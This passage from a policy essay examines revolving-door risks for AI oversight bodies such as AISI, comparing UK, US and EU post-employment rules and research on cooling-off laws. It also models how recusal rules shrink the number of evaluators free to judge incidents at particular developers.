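The department must tell the new employer about any conditions, but the rules set no penalty for breaking them. In Sunak's case, Anthropic also agreed in writing to follow ACOBA's conditions and keep his role separate from lobbying. A developer's written promise may be the most practical safeguard in the British system, since the company wants to keep its relationship with the government.

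Under the rules, departments should find a leaver other work during the waiting period, and may consider paying her if they can't. At AISI's top technical salary, paying ten leavers for a year would cost £1.45 million before pension contributions.

### Post-employment law in the United States and the EU

The US rules carry criminal penalties but target a narrower range of behaviour. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that section 207 of title 18 focuses on former employees who try to influence the officials they used to work with. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a law textbook chapter, describes federal ethics law as aiming to regulate the pull of private employment, which it "cannot prohibit".

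Some of section 207 applies to all former officials, such as the limits on representing a private client in a matter they handled in government. The cooling-off period in section 207(c) applies only to senior staff, mostly those whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). For one year they may not contact their former agency to influence it on any matter, even one that began after they left. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023, *Closing the Revolving Door*).

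A senior CAISI official could still join OpenAI the day after leaving. She couldn't call CAISI to dispute a finding, but she could tell an OpenAI colleague what to argue on the call. She could also talk to Congress or another agency about CAISI's work. The law protects her former colleagues from pressure but lets her new employer use what she knows, within the limits of confidentiality rules.

Bank supervision has a stronger rule, which temporarily bars some examiners from working for a bank they examined. Congress created it in a 2004 law, and the Federal Register's *One Year Post Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) sets out how the regulators applied it. According to the Federal Reserve's *SR 21-13 / CA 21-10*, the rule covers anyone who served as a senior examiner of a bank for at least two of their last 12 months at a regional Reserve Bank. For one year after leaving,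 they may not take pay from that bank as an employee, director or consultant. If they do, the regulator must seek an order removing them.

Federal Reserve (2016) widened the definition of a senior examiner to cover about 250 people, up from about 100, and barred former Reserve Bank officers from representing firms before the Fed for a year. Federal Reserve OIG, the Fed's internal watchdog, later found that the four regional Reserve Banks it examined used different methods to decide who counted as a senior examiner.

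The bank rule works because there are plenty of banks. An examiner who has spent a year at Goldman Sachs can still go to JPMorgan. Under the same rule, an AISI tester who had spent two months on each of five developers' models in her last year could not join any of them for a year, which would shut her out of the whole frontier industry. AISI could avoid that by assigning each tester to one or two companies, but it would lose the comparisons that experienced testers can make across companies.

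Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires EU officials to tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. For 12 months after leaving, former senior officials generally can't lobby their old institution on matters they handled. Article 11a requires serving staff to report personal interests that could impair their independence. Formally, these rules give the AI Office more control over departing staff than CAISI has. But many AI Office staff are on contracts of at most six years, and if the office used its power often, good candidates might decide not to apply.

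### Whether cooling-off laws change conduct

A short delay does little to reduce the reward for leniency. If leniency raises an AISI tester's chance of being hired by a developer by 5 percentage points, her expected gain is £42,750 for each year in the job, or £213,750 if she expects to stay five years. A one-year wait on public pay removes one of those years and leaves £171,000, four-fifths of the incentive. The wait does more to limit the use of contacts and secrets, which lose much of their value in a year.

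Kalmenovitz and his co-authors found that US officials give up pay to avoid these limits. In records of 22 million federal employees, they found unusual clusters of salaries just below the section 207(c) threshold at 33 agencies. About half of the staff whose pay put them in a position to stay below the threshold appeared to do so, accepting an average of $6,400 less.

SEC staff were largely exempt from the limit until 2014, which made it possible to test whether the limit changed their conduct. After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers just above the threshold brought more enforcement cases than those just below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues concluded that lawyers with less to gain from an industry job became less lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence that strict SEC lawyers got better jobs.

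However, lawyers could choose which side of the threshold they were on. The share just below it rose from 64% to 94% after the change, so the few who stayed above it may have been people who had never wanted a job in industry. The researchers controlled for experience and office, but that wouldn't remove this difference in career goals.

In a model from the same study, doubling the ban to two years cut leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, because officials could avoid the ban by keeping their pay low. Doubling what officials stand to lose from being caught, for instance through closer supervision, cut leniency by 50% and recruitment by 4%. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, such as how strongly people respond to pay, but they suggest that checking officials' work reduces leniency more than delaying their next job does.

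Other studies have found mixed results. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Brancaccio and Kang on state officials who help issue municipal bonds. After states limited the jobs these officials could take after leaving, the bonds became less complex, which suggests that underwriters had less influence. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) found that similar laws for utility regulators lowered industrial electricity prices only temporarily.

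In 2007 Congress set a pay threshold above which its own staff faced lobbying restrictions after they left. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff kept their pay below it, as federal employees did under section 207(c). Other research, summarised by Kalmenovitz and his co-authors, found that fewer covered staff became lobbyists but that demand rose for staff who weren't covered. An AI oversight body that restricted only its senior testers might lead developers to hire their deputies instead.

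### Whether they deter applicants

The best evidence on recruitment concerns US state legislators. Fisman and his co-authors compared states that adopted cooling-off laws with states that had not yet adopted them or never did, using elections from 1968 to 2022. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from about 6.1% to 2.2%.

The restrictions also discouraged people from running for office. The average number of new candidates per race fell by 0.14, from 0.92, and incumbents became more likely to run again. The drop was steeper among moderates and independents. Fisman and colleagues explain this with a model in which people with strong convictions run anyway, while others consider what the job will lead to. Their findings on candidates' education were mixed, and they cite a study of Italian local politics in which restrictions were associated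 with better-educated politicians.

A similar selection might occur at AISI, though its testers aren't politicians. If a strict rule put off researchers who wanted to return to industry, those who still came might be the ones most worried about AI. That would reduce the risk of leniency and widen the gap in outlook between the institute and the companies.

Utility regulators are closer to AI testers, since both jobs need technical knowledge. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused these differences. But the findings fit the worry about Japan's no-return rule for its nuclear regulator, that a rule protecting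 independence can leave a regulator with fewer people who understand the industry.

### Ten evaluators, two companies

Recusal can also leave an oversight body short of staff even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose a body has ten senior evaluators, four from company A, three from company B and three from elsewhere, and nobody may judge a former employer. Six can then judge A and seven can judge B, but only three can compare A with B or judge an incident that involves both.

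If the body applied Christiano's broader recusal, so that former company staff stayed out of all model evaluations, only three people could evaluate models. Treating rivals' models as a conflict would therefore halve the team available for A and cut the team for B by slightly more than half.

The numbers look worse on a night shift. If n of the ten people have no conflicts and the body puts two of the ten on call at random, the chance that neither has a conflict is n(n − 1) ÷ 90.

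| Who is involved | Evaluators free to judge | Both people on call are free | At least one is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6 | 33% | 87% |
| Company B | 7 | 47% | 93% |
| Both companies | 3 | 7% | 53% |

An incident can involve more than one developer, as AISI's own did in July 2026, when it involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On these numbers, if a body had called two people at random, there would have been a nearly even chance that neither could judge such an incident.

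Letting recusals expire would help. Suppose two of the four people from A and one of the three from B left those companies long ago, hold no shares in them and have no exit agreements that still bind them. If the body lets them judge their former companies, eight people can judge A, eight can judge B and six can judge both. But a former employee may still have friends at the company and share its idea of what is normal, so the body would accept some risk to double the number of people who can judge both.

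### An incident team that must act within hours

An oversight body should know in advance who can't judge which company, and always have someone free of conflicts on call, because checking for conflicts after an incident begins would delay its response. If three such people shared the week, each would be on call for 56 hours, and illness or a holiday would quickly make the rota unworkable. AISI and CAISI could lend each other reviewers, though a reviewer would need clearance to see the other government's files.

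Full recusal would also waste what former employees know. The person from A may be the only one who can say which server to check. EPSRC, a British research funder that borrows academics from universities, has more flexible rules. Its executive secondees can join broad strategic discussions after declaring their interests. They can contribute expertise to plans for a whole field, but can't take formal decisions that could benefit their own institutions. EPSRC also keeps them out of decisions about awarding money in their areas of expertise, though they can still check that the documents are clearly worded.

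An incident team could divide its work in a similar way. The evaluator from A could explain the company's systems, request records and interpret the logs. She would not grade the incident's severity or decide whom to warn, and the team would write down her advice.

An official who used to work at company A should be able to make the response to an incident there stricter but not milder. If she thinks the incident is worse than her colleagues believe, loyalty can hardly be the reason, so she should be able to trigger an alert herself. If she thinks it is less serious, someone with no tie to A should have to agree before she can make the response milder. The same rule would work badly for people from a competitor, B, who might have reasons to exaggerate A's trouble. They should be able to call for an urgent review of A but not an immediate public warning.

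This causes little delay, since the former employee can start work at once, but it only works if at least one neutral person understands the evidence well enough to disagree with her. If that person accepts whatever she says, the team appears to be following a recusal rule but doesn't get the protection the rule is meant to provide.

### Higher pay and mixed teams

Higher pay would reduce the need for some of these rules by making industry jobs less tempting, but it is an expensive way to change incentives. Paying each of 100 technical staff another £145,000 a year would cost £14.5 million, about a quarter of AISI's annual budget, and a tester would still stand to gain more than four-fifths as much from leniency. A paid waiting year for ten leavers would cost a tenth as much as the raises.

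Pay is better at keeping people. If a raise doubled the average stay from two years to four, and new testers needed six months to learn the job, the share of staff still learning would fall from a quarter to an eighth. A team of 100 would have about 12 more fully trained people at any time. A larger salary might also attract strong candidates from universities, who have no ties to a developer. In the United States, raising someone's basic pay above the section 207(c) threshold would also subject them to the one-year limit on contacting their old agency, and federal salary records suggest that some people would turn down the raise.

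Recusal rules are less disruptive when evaluators come from several developers. An oversight body could cap the number of senior evaluators from any one developer, so that no company's habits became the team's standard. Recusals would still limit the team's work. If the ten evaluators came in pairs from five developers, eight could judge an incident at any one of those companies and six could judge an incident involving two, but nobody could judge a ranking of all five.

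A body that compares developers therefore needs a core of evaluators who have never worked for any of them. Replacing one of the four people from A with someone from a university or a national laboratory would raise the number who can judge both companies from three to four, and would still leave three people with inside knowledge of A. AISI already trains such evaluators, including the head of its red team, and they become more valuable as they gain experience. They are also the people developers most want to hire, so the pay rises and paid waiting periods would do most good if the body offered them to this core first.
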